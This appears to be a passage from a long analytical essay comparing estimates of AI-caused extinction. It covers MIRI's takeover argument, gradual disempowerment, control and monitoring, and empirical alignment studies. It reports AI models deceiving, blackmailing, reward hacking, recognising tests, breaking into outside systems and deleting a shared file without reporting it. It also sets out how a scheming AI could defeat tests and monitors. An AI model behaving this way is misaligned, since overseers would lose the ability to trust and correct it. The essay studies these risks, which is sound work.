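The pattern has exceptions. A system that cares only about finishing a report by five o'clock gains little from conquering the world, and trying to would probably delay the report. A system whose main aim is to do as its operators ask, including stopping when told to, has a reason to allow shutdown. Researchers call such a system corrigible. MIRI argues that developers would have to instil this aim through training, which present methods can't do reliably. Instrumental convergence explains why a misaligned system would come into conflict with people, but it doesn't make misalignment more likely. It therefore adds little to the estimate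 for anyone who thinks developers can usually get roughly the goals they want.

MIRI also warns against reasoning that an unknown goal is as likely to be good as bad. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but the chance of winning is not 50 percent. Most conceivable goals leave no place for human beings, so a goal picked at random would probably be bad for them. Training doesn't pick goals at random, and the dispute is over how much it improves the odds.

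Fortnow granted the next step. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people do. Each week would give them nearly two hundred years of thinking time. MIRI concedes that their technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. But people can plan more carefully when experiments are slow. Google's programmers try several designs a day, while the designers of space probes simulate everything they can and build once. A very fast thinker could treat every project like a space probe. MIRI expects a conflict with such an opponent to resemble one between a modern army and an eleventh-century army. The AI could also prepare several plans at once and would need only one to succeed. MIRI adds that if the AI won, it would use the planet in ways that people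 could not survive.

### One try

All of this could be true without making extinction probable. Early aircraft crashed often, and aviation became safe because engineers studied the wreckage. Suppose that any single attempt to align a superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of working. If humanity can make ten independent attempts and learn which one worked, the chance of at least one success rises to about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The claim that humanity gets only one attempt raises the estimate of extinction more than any other claim in the argument.

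The argument is that people can safely test an alignment method only on systems too weak to take over, but they need it to work on a system strong enough to do so. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game in which they know they are being observed. The only direct test is to hand over the power, and if the method then fails, nobody can correct it. Moving cautiously in small steps doesn't remove the point at which a system becomes able to take over. Yudkowsky compares the situation to a city raising a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, and however much its keepers learn while it is small, it will one day be able to burn down the city, and what they learned must still hold then.

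In *Resources for Chapter 10*, Yudkowsky and Soares define the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe, and call it a "cursed" problem. The book's comparisons include space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but can't visit for repairs. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, eleven months after launch and a few days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators concluded that propellant had probably leaked past valves during the long flight and burst a pipe.

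Space flight also includes first attempts that succeeded. The two Viking craft of 1976 were NASA's first attempts to land on Mars, and both landed safely. People can solve a problem at the first attempt if they understand it well enough beforehand. MIRI would reply that the Viking engineers had a sound theory of gravity, heat and rocket engines, and that no comparable theory exists of the minds that training produces. So the single-try claim is persuasive in large part because alignment is poorly understood today. If alignment became a mature science, the threshold would remain, but there would be much less reason to expect failure on crossing it.

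For years the two sides argued about slightly different things. Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky switched between claiming that alignment has to work on the first critical try and claiming that nobody can learn anything useful before then. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never made the second claim, and that the question has always been whether people will learn enough before that try.

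Put that way, the disagreement is about quantities. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, has argued that a difference between test and use proves little by itself, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thinks critics have to say which difference would cause the failure. Yudkowsky answered with an illustration. Suppose two dozen things change when AI becomes able to take over. If researchers have already seen early forms of twelve and foresee another six, the remaining six will still catch everyone by surprise.

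Whether six surprises are too many depends on how dangerous each one is. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of being fatal, humanity would have about a 74 percent chance of surviving all six. The probability of disaster would exceed 75 percent only if each surprise had about a 21 percent chance or more of being fatal. Yudkowsky thinks the real situation is worse than his illustration, because companies in a race will not look for every problem or wait for tested solutions. That may be true, but it is a judgement about companies and governments, and it doesn't follow from the argument that humanity gets only one try.

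The claim also assumes that humanity would not survive the first serious failure. If a system tried to take over too early and failed, its makers would learn from it, and humanity would get something closer to a second try. MIRI thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to make this mistake because it would wait until it was sure to win. It is less clear that every weaker system before it would also wait.

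### Losing control without a takeover

Several people with very high estimates are at least as worried about a process in which no AI deceives anyone. Duvenaud and Krueger, with Jan Kulveit and others, argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate if treated badly enough. If AI does all of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends, and people lose the bargaining power it gave them.

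Competition keeps the process going even if nobody wants the result. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind its rivals. Laws could hold the process back, but companies that earn their money from AI would lobby legislators, and voters would get much of their information and advice from AI. As people lose control of one institution, they also find it harder to use the others to regain it.

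Critch has described how this could kill people as well as leave them powerless. In his 2021 scenario, automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, forming what he calls a production web. The web grows too fast for anyone to regulate and gradually uses up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. This could happen even if no company is hostile to humans and each does what its owners asked.

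Economists' standard argument for being less gloomy is comparative advantage. A stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one even if it is better at everything, because its time is better spent on what it does best. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses after cars were invented. Once horses cost more to keep than their work was worth, their survival depended on how much people liked them. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, which gives them claims on the wealth that machines produce even if nobody needs their labour. But those claims hold only while institutions enforce them, and the fear is that those institutions will no longer be accountable to people.

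Hendrycks extends the argument from competition. According to *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, he expects AI systems to undergo natural selection, in which those that preserve themselves and gather resources spread at the expense of the rest. Boudry and Friederich doubt this, for much the same reason that others doubt the evolution analogy. They liken AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people with foresight decide what survives and may well favour obedience. But they accept that AI systems could be a grave danger if they came to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

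Gradual disempowerment could happen in many of the cases where MIRI's argument fails, so it raises a person's total probability of doom. Someone might put the chance of a sudden takeover at 60 percent and, if none occurs, the chance of a permanent gradual loss of control at 40 percent. Their total would be 76 percent (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although neither danger alone reaches 75 percent. Solving alignment in the narrow sense would not prevent a gradual loss of control, since a perfectly obedient AI can still put its owner's competitors out of business. But the higher total applies mainly to the broad reading of doom, because a gradual loss of control need not kill anyone except in scenarios like Critch's.

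The argument also depends on politics more than MIRI's does. The process would take years and much of it would be visible, so voters and governments would have time to object. Krueger is trying to get them to object. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that he helped to establish a British government institute for studying AI risks and has since called many current methods "silly". Through a new organisation, Evitable, he is urging governments to end the race to superintelligence.

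### Whether control is possible at all

MIRI believes that people could in principle learn to build safe superintelligence, though it might take several generations of researchers. Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.9 percent or more, thinks they never will. In his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) and earlier papers, he argues that no method of controlling a superintelligence can be complete.

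Yampolskiy argues that people can't foresee in detail what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goal. Someone who could foresee every move of a stronger chess player would be just as strong. People can't fully check a superintelligence either, because any program or person that does the checking needs checking too. Yampolskiy also argues that the idea of control is itself flawed. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under direct control stops at once in the middle of the motorway. A car that interprets the order sensibly pulls over first. One that understands the passenger even better guesses why they want to stop and drives on to the next service station. Each improvement makes the car safer but gives the passenger less control over it.

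If Yampolskiy is right, the argument no longer depends on the condition about present methods. Better methods would not prevent extinction, and a pause to develop them would only delay it. This is why his estimate can be so much higher than those of people who share most of his worries.

But being unable to guarantee safety does not make disaster likely. Nobody can prove that a particular bridge will never collapse, yet people cross bridges every day. The car example establishes even less, since most passengers would be willing to ride in the car that takes them to the service station. Yampolskiy's argument that disaster is nearly certain relies on time. He compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because it would have to work without one fatal error, through every upgrade, for as long as it exists.

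A small annual risk can become large over time, but the total depends on the rate. A constant risk of 1 percent a year adds up to 63 percent over a century. To reach 99.9 percent, the risk would have to be about 6.7 percent every year. It would have to stay that high even after decades of safe operation, when people would presumably have learned something about running such systems and the systems themselves might be helping to prevent mistakes. Yampolskiy's proofs concern whether an error is possible, not how often fatal errors would occur.

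## The case for a moderate estimate, roughly 10 to 75 percent

Many people accept most of MIRI's premises and still put the probability of doom at 20 or 50 percent. They agree that AI could go far beyond human ability, that training could give it aims nobody chose, and that people would probably lose a conflict with it. They disagree with MIRI about how likely something is to interrupt this sequence. Training might produce tolerable aims, monitoring might catch bad ones in time, early AI systems might help make later ones safe, and governments might force companies to slow down. Moderates think each of these partial safeguards has a real chance of working, and that nobody knows enough to rule them all out.

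Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book's argument depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Ignorance also counts against optimism. Geoffrey Irving, who puts the danger at 50 percent if someone builds superintelligence, discussed the companies' plans with Tom Reed on a podcast in June 2026. He is alarmed that nobody has a strong argument that things will go well. A person with no strong argument on either side could reasonably answer 50 percent, but could also answer 20 or 5 percent, so moderates need some account of how humanity might survive.

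### Surviving by luck

Holden Karnofsky titled his 2023 essay "Success without dignity" in response to Yudkowsky, who had suggested a year earlier that humanity's chances were so poor that it should aim to die with dignity. Karnofsky thought humanity would have more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the small field working to prevent AI catastrophe stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries.

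In the first stage of Karnofsky's story, developers build AI of roughly human ability that happens to be safe. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing probably has the concepts of doing what its supervisor hopes for and of making the supervisor think it did well. Acting on either can earn rewards in training. If a system of that ability would struggle to get deception past even fairly basic checks, further training may favour honest behaviour. The odds improve if developers reward each step of the work, because rewarding only the final result leaves long stretches that nobody inspects. It would also help if an AI could be very capable without having ambitious aims of its own, which Karnofsky considered an open question.

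Developers could improve their chances without a breakthrough. They could train AI monitors to make the strongest case that another system is dangerous, and have people examine a random sample of those arguments in depth. They could search for situations in which a model misbehaves and train the behaviour out. They might also find a way to train a model on its own internal states, so that it loses reward for dishonesty even when its output looks fine.

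One company's safe AI doesn't prevent another company from building a dangerous one, and this is the problem in the second stage. By then, however, AI systems could do a great deal of safety research. Karnofsky described three ways in which this might be enough:

- Researchers find a cheap alignment method that works on stronger systems too, and most developers adopt it.
- Someone demonstrates the danger so convincingly that governments monitor AI projects and enforce standards.
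- AI becomes so good at finding and repairing security flaws that people can contain even extremely capable systems.

After any of these, misaligned systems would be rare, and people and their aligned AI could use their greater numbers to keep it that way. Safety research would not have to keep pace with the rest of AI research for long, since one decisive result might be enough.

Some of the lucky conditions in the first stage no longer hold. In 2023 the best models had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. Karnofsky thought this was favourable but correctly guessed that the situation would get worse. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that developers now train agents to get as much reward as they can. He added that recent incidents suggest the danger of agents undermining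 human control is more than theoretical. The agents that shared a message board before the Hugging Face break-in are a particular problem for the watchdog idea, because it fails if AI systems cooperate with the systems they are supposed to report.

Karnofsky considered three objections: that AI might go from human level to far beyond it too quickly, that even human-level AI might need ambitious aims, and that a few misaligned systems might do fatal damage even if aligned ones outnumber them. He thought each was less than 50 percent likely to be right. The chance that at least one is right could still be well above 50 percent. Suppose each has a 40 percent chance of being right, and disaster follows if any of them is. If they are independent, the chance of disaster is 78 percent (1 − 0.6³). If they are all right or all wrong together, it is 40 percent.

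Karnofsky's deeper reason for hope is that successful human efforts usually look terrible up close. People eradicated smallpox and have avoided using a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite plenty of incompetence. A mosquito net full of holes may still prevent malaria. Pessimists can answer that the smallpox virus couldn't study the vaccination campaign and plan around it, as an advanced AI might. Nuclear rivals did study each other, but each had cities to lose. Karnofsky thinks ordinary luck might be enough, while Daniel Kokotajlo, whose estimate is 70 to 80 percent, told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that he expects terrible consequences "unless we get extremely lucky".

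### Many measures that each help a little

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, wrote in 2025 that the risk of AI takeover is "high, but not extremely high". He was commenting on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by MIRI's Rob Bensinger. He gave 1 to 40 percent as an example, meaning the range to cover a family of views that includes Christiano's and Shlegeris's. His own estimate of existential risk from AI is 1 to 10 percent, which puts him at the optimistic edge of the moderate group or just outside it.

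MacAskill recommends doing nearly everything that might help, including technical research, ways to slow an intelligence explosion, controls that let people use AI they don't fully trust, and even agreements with misaligned systems. Suppose the risk would be 60 percent if nobody did anything, and each of five measures removes 15 percent of whatever risk remains. One measure would reduce the risk to 51 percent, while all five would reduce it to about 27 percent.

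This view doesn't require much faith in AI companies. In the same discussion, Shlegeris said he understood MacAskill to regard them as reckless and incompetent about these risks, relative to the stakes. MacAskill is more hopeful than MIRI about how things will go if people handle the problem badly.

One critic replied that MacAskill's "easier wins" are not wins, because they would not bring the risk of takeover below 50 percent. MacAskill had asked how anyone could be so confident that all this work would be insufficient, and the critic asked in return why anyone should be confident that it would be sufficient. This is a fair challenge to MacAskill's own estimate of 1 to 10 percent. It is a much weaker challenge to someone whose estimate is 40 percent, who already thinks the measures may well fail. An estimate above 75 percent, however, requires confidence that they will fail.

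Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, suspects that pessimists often reach this confidence through a bad habit of thought in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense." If there is some pressure to build AI that pursues goals, they assume that extremely goal-directed AI will appear almost at once. If AI can speed up AI research, they assume the speed-up has no limit. They dismiss delays that can't last forever and regulations that would miss some dangerous projects. Grace called this a weak and possibly unfair guess.

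The objection also applies to stories about takeover. A plan that relies on an engineered disease needs a laboratory, materials and working designs, and people could interrupt it at several points. An AI that gained little from additional power might prefer a safe bargain to a risky war. Anyone who assumes the AI has many possible plans should also count the many ways people could disrupt them.

The pessimists' argument doesn't require unlimited forces, however. The chess program Stockfish has finite strength and still beats every human player. A five-year delay helps only if researchers use it to solve alignment. Grace's objection is a good reason to reject any argument that moves straight from "there is pressure towards this" to "this will happen", but it doesn't show how strong the pressures are. Christiano fears a very rapid intelligence explosion, yet he describes the evidence on how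 much AI progress would speed up further AI research as very uncertain.

### Strange behaviour without a single aim

The safeguards would be needed less if training rarely produced AI that wanted power. In January, Amodei (2026) made this part of the moderate case in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in concluding that a careful company can build advanced AI safely. But he concedes that a "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He asks readers to picture this country as 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions in the time anyone else takes one.

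Amodei rejects the idea that AI simply does what its makers ask, because every major developer has seen its models deceive, cheat or behave in other ways that nobody wanted. He also rejects the argument that training on many different tasks will inevitably teach AI to seek power because power helps with all of them. He thinks its proponents mistake a plausible story about incentives for proof, and assume that an AI would pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers find instead that a model picks up many humanlike characters, or personas, from the text it learns from, and that later training strengthens some of them over others.

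This makes failure harder to predict, and Amodei does not think it makes AI safe. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or take a moral idea to a murderous extreme. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had come to see itself as a bad character. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them find flaws. Amodei concludes that misalignment is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but that the risk is real and hard to remove. He proposes better training, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, monitoring with public disclosure of problems, and laws that bind careless companies as well as careful ones. He believes "our odds are good" if people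 act decisively.

The cheating experiment supports both sides. The repair was easy, which encourages those who expect many small, fixable faults. But researchers could make it only because they had seen the fault in a system too weak to do much harm. Amodei himself expects such traps to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it then has many more ways to act and to hide what it does. MIRI's argument that humanity gets only one try is about this transition.

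In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei's essay never engages with the pessimists' actual arguments and considers only modest gains in ability, as though progress would mostly stop once the "country of geniuses" existed. The second objection is more damaging, because the evidence about personas comes from systems that people can still study and correct. It may not apply to systems trained far more for results and far less through anything resembling imitation. Amodei's argument does weaken the claim that training must produce a ruthless planner, but it gives little reason to think that a much stronger successor would keep a humanlike character.

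### Even odds at full speed

Christiano agrees with the pessimists on more points than Amodei does. He thinks no single current alignment method has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. His estimates are moderate largely because he believes people could still slow down or take other precautions.

Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hopes the true figure is lower because governments will intervene, but even then he considers the risk "exceptionally high."

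Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, applied the coin-flip estimate to the next year or so. This seems to conflate it with a separate estimate of "maybe 20 percent" for a broader kind of harm within a year. A few days after the lectures, Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, gave further figures in a podcast (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His estimates from that autumn, including two from a footnote to his September statement, are listed below.

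| Month | Outcome | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% |
| September | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% |
| November | AI takeover | 3 years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| November | AI takeover | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November | AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | Well above 10% |
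| November | Misalignment ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | None | Perhaps 20% |

Christiano's 15 percent and 50 percent estimates cover the same three years. If he had held both at once, he would have had to put the chance of full-speed development at 30 percent or less, since 30 percent of 50 percent is already 15 percent. He had probably become more pessimistic between September and November, so this calculation is only a guide, but it shows how much his optimism depended on people slowing down.

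Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks a significant slowdown is unlikely. For anyone who agrees, the 50 percent estimate is close to a forecast. That estimate also covers only three years. If humanity survived them and then faced a 50 percent risk again, the total risk across both periods would be 75 percent.

Poor security could make a pause fail even if everyone at the company supported it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company slowed down for safety while its methods were this easy to steal, a rival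 could take them and get ahead.

### One opponent against every safeguard

Pessimists extend this point to the whole moderate case, arguing that several safeguards give little protection if one thing can defeat them all. A capable AI that was scheming would recognise tests and behave well in them, so they would reveal nothing. It might persuade the AIs that monitor it, or they might share its aims because developers had trained them in the same way. Training on its internal states could teach it to disguise them, a danger Karnofsky himself mentioned. Safeguards that look fairly good when researchers test them separately on weaker systems might then all fail at once for the same reason.

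Amodei accepts part of this. To the suggestion that many AI systems could keep one another in check, as people do, he answers that companies use similar alignment techniques, which "may fail in a correlated way," and that many of the systems may derive from the same few base models. He reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it treated a test as real.

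The objection is strong against measures to catch or contain an already hostile superintelligence, but weaker against the rest of the moderate case. If training happens to produce an AI without dangerous aims, there is no adversary to defeat the other safeguards. If a government halts development before a superintelligence is built, it doesn't have to outwit one. Karnofsky intended his watchdogs for AI of about human ability, which could make mistakes and might not be able to fool every check at once. For the pessimists' case to hold, the period in which such checks work has to be too short to matter, or people have to fail to use it.

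These other safeguards can still fail together even if no AI schemes against them. A company racing its competitors may shorten its tests, neglect its security and lobby against regulation at the same time. The moderate case is therefore weaker than the number of safeguards suggests, although the safeguards don't all share a single point of failure.

### From 20 percent to 70

People who put the probability of extinction at 20 percent may agree with people who put it at 70 percent about how the danger arises. Suppose each person estimates the probability of three steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened: someone builds superintelligence before anyone has a reliable way to align it, its aims conflict with human control, and the remaining safeguards fail. Estimates of 60 percent for each step multiply to about 22 percent, and estimates of 90 percent multiply to about 73 percent.

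Much of the gap comes from how suddenly people expect AI to improve. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI does all AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do now. Others expect ten years' worth or more, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger speedup. He thinks this may explain much of the difference between him and Carl Shulman, a more worried researcher. Faster progress affects all three answers because it leaves less time to develop alignment methods, makes the final system less like the ones researchers tested, and gives governments less warning.

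People also start from different assumptions about what happens by default. Karnofsky treats takeover as a fairly specific event, so he thinks pessimists have to show why it should be expected. Mowshowitz starts nearer to MIRI's view that survival is what needs explaining. His *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* softens the title's claim to "everyone (probably) dies" if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions. His estimate of 70 percent is closer to MIRI's than to MacAskill's.

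Neither starting point is itself evidence, and new evidence can change people's estimates a lot within the range. Christiano's estimate for the following year rose from 4 percent to about 10 percent in roughly two months. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results show how quickly AI is becoming more capable, but they give almost no evidence about its aims.

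## The case for less than 10 percent

People who put the probability below 10 percent have quite different views of the danger. Some accept MIRI's account of how AI could end humanity but think something will very probably stop that from happening, and they usually estimate a few percent. Others, such as LeCun, think the account is wrong about machines, or about how societies adopt new technology, and their estimates are close to zero.

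### Five chances to avoid disaster

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog accepts that advanced AI is dangerous. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he listed five things that could prevent an AI takeover and estimated how likely each is to do so if all the earlier ones fail.

| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
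| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives AI acceptable aims | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut dangerous AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | **2.6%** |

The last column comes from multiplying the chances of failure: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026. He doesn't find the result comforting, because it means a misaligned AI is more likely to kill a given reader, or leave them in a world that humans no longer control, than a car accident is to kill them.

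He uses "ordinary training" to mean roughly what companies do now, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. He compares it to feeding a rat for one behaviour and shocking it for another. If ordinary training fails, researchers can still run experiments impossible on people, such as putting the same mind in the same situation again and again. He also expects an AI that wanted power to try something drastic before it was strong enough to win, and thinks people would then react as they did to nuclear energy after Chernobyl. An AI might also need experiments too large to hide, or there may be no cheap technology that kills everyone.

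The two rows about alignment lower his estimate the most, together reducing it by 91 percent. Someone who accepted his other three figures but was certain that alignment would fail would get 29 percent, still far below 75. The total stays under 10 percent if alignment succeeds about two-thirds of the time or more.

The 2.6 percent covers only misaligned AI. He puts the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way, such as deliberate misuse, at about 8 percent. The two figures add up to more than 10 percent, so his estimate on the broad reading of doom is just above the range his calculation is supposed to support.

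Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered him in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. MIRI's staff distrust multiplying a chain of moderate probabilities, but some of Harms's objections concern these particular numbers. The third row applies only if ordinary training has already failed, yet several of the blogger's reasons for optimism there amount to more training of the same kind. The failure of the usual methods should also lead people to conclude that the problem is harder than it had looked. If that reduced the chance of finding better methods from 70 to 40 percent, the total would double to 5.2 percent.

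The row about near misses has a similar weakness. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each of these five conditions has an 80 percent chance, all five hold 33 percent of the time, compared with the blogger's 60 percent. Making both changes raises the total to 8.7 percent, more than three times the original figure but still less than 10.

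The omissions are harder to fix, because adjusting the five numbers can't account for a danger that isn't on the list. Companies might not adopt a good alignment method if it made their products slower or more expensive. One hostile system among many friendly ones might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that nobody could defend against. People might also lose control gradually, without a takeover.

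Harms also thought the blogger was more confident of a good outcome than the average expert. A reader pointed out that the median AI researcher in a survey had answered 5 percent, which is not far from the blogger's 2.6 percent. The mean in that survey was about 16 percent, so the comparison depends on which average is used.

### What present training achieves

Both alignment rows depend on what people infer from existing models. Bentham's Bulldog finds those models "nice and friendly". Harms replied that no existing AI is aligned, and today's systems look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm when they go wrong. He doubted that RLHF could ever be enough, because it rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear. He also asked whether Claude, which relies more on written principles, has the right position on population ethics, the question of how many people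 should exist.

One reader thought this set an absurd standard, arguing that an AI that takes over a person's job needs to be at least as decent as that person but doesn't need to have solved ethics. In the discussion under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms agreed that perfection was unnecessary and called Claude "shockingly good at behaving in nice ways". But he wanted a higher standard for a system that may one day hold great power, and he noted that other companies' models have failed more obviously.

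People can consider present models well aligned and still reject a low estimate of extinction risk. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Later models' good behaviour must carry over to situations unlike those in training, and researchers have begun to measure whether it does.

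In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

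The researchers then tried conversations in which a person with an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice. The AI faces no temptation and takes no action. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of this material worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The content of the advice mattered a lot: when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

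This is some of the best evidence for a low estimate, because a model that had only memorised a list of forbidden acts would probably not have learned much from advising somebody else. But the same experiments showed that training directly on dilemmas like those in the test could bring the test score close to zero while improving the model's behaviour elsewhere much less. A company that trained this way might therefore release a badly aligned model with an excellent score. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's smaller models. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they say that aligning superintelligence is an unsolved problem.

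Some fixes do still work on larger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. That is encouraging for the next generation or two of models, though superintelligence might differ from present systems in much more than size.

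Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less hopeful account of Anthropic's experience. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that carries over and found some, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Their results suggest what a careful company might achieve, but a hurried one may be more likely to get the results Lindsey describes.

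Another of the blogger's reasons for optimism is that models express no serious thoughts of takeover in the reasoning they write down before answering. Lindsey weakens this argument too. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so the absence of such thoughts from the written reasoning is less reassuring than it used to be.

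Results also vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

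The low scores count against the idea that training a capable agent inevitably produces one that cheats. But some models scored high, and the second row of the blogger's table requires acceptable aims in nearly every system powerful enough to matter, so an estimate shouldn't rest on the best-behaved model alone. Google's three models range from 8 to 63 percent, so even a single company doesn't get consistent results.

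Cheating on a chore is much less serious than seizing power, but it may still be a useful warning, as the headline quotation in Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests. In the experiment that Amodei described, a model that had learned to cheat went on to misbehave in other ways. Agents that rarely cheat alone can also cheat often when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70 percent of those agents cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had never seen a cheat.

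More serious misbehaviour seems to be rare so far. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests they had been told were simulated, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four known break-ins and nothing else as severe. Claude probably had no opportunity to do anything comparable in most of the recorded activity, so four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate. But the search does suggest that Claude was not routinely attacking outside systems unnoticed.

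Together, these results suggest that MIRI's near-certainty that ordinary training will fail is too strong, because some of that training carries over further than MIRI's theory would predict. They don't justify the blogger's 70 percent either. That figure requires good behaviour to carry over to systems far more capable than any in these experiments, including systems from the companies with the worst results.

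### A theory without evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize draw a much stronger conclusion from the behaviour of present models. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. The Mechanize writers reply that a colleague's homemade cookies might also be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

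People trust a colleague's cookies because they have long experience of colleagues, who hardly ever poison anyone. They have no such experience of machines more capable than themselves, so the comparison assumes much of what it is meant to prove. But it does expose a weakness in MIRI's position. If the theory predicts friendly behaviour from both safe and dangerous models, years of friendly behaviour can't refute it, and MIRI needs some other observation that could.

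Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of bad behaviour on their website, including a model that resorted to blackmail, one that flattered its users and one that praised Hitler. The Mechanize writers think these examples support the opposite theory, since people also blackmail, flatter and admire tyrants. If AI's faults are human ones, its aims may not be alien. A reader replied that an AI with humanlike aims could still be dangerous, as any one person with far more power than everyone else combined would be, simply because that person's preferences would differ from other people's. This is a good reason not to treat "humanlike" as meaning "safe", but humanlike aims would still make some outcomes less likely, such as an AI that destroys humanity without a second thought.

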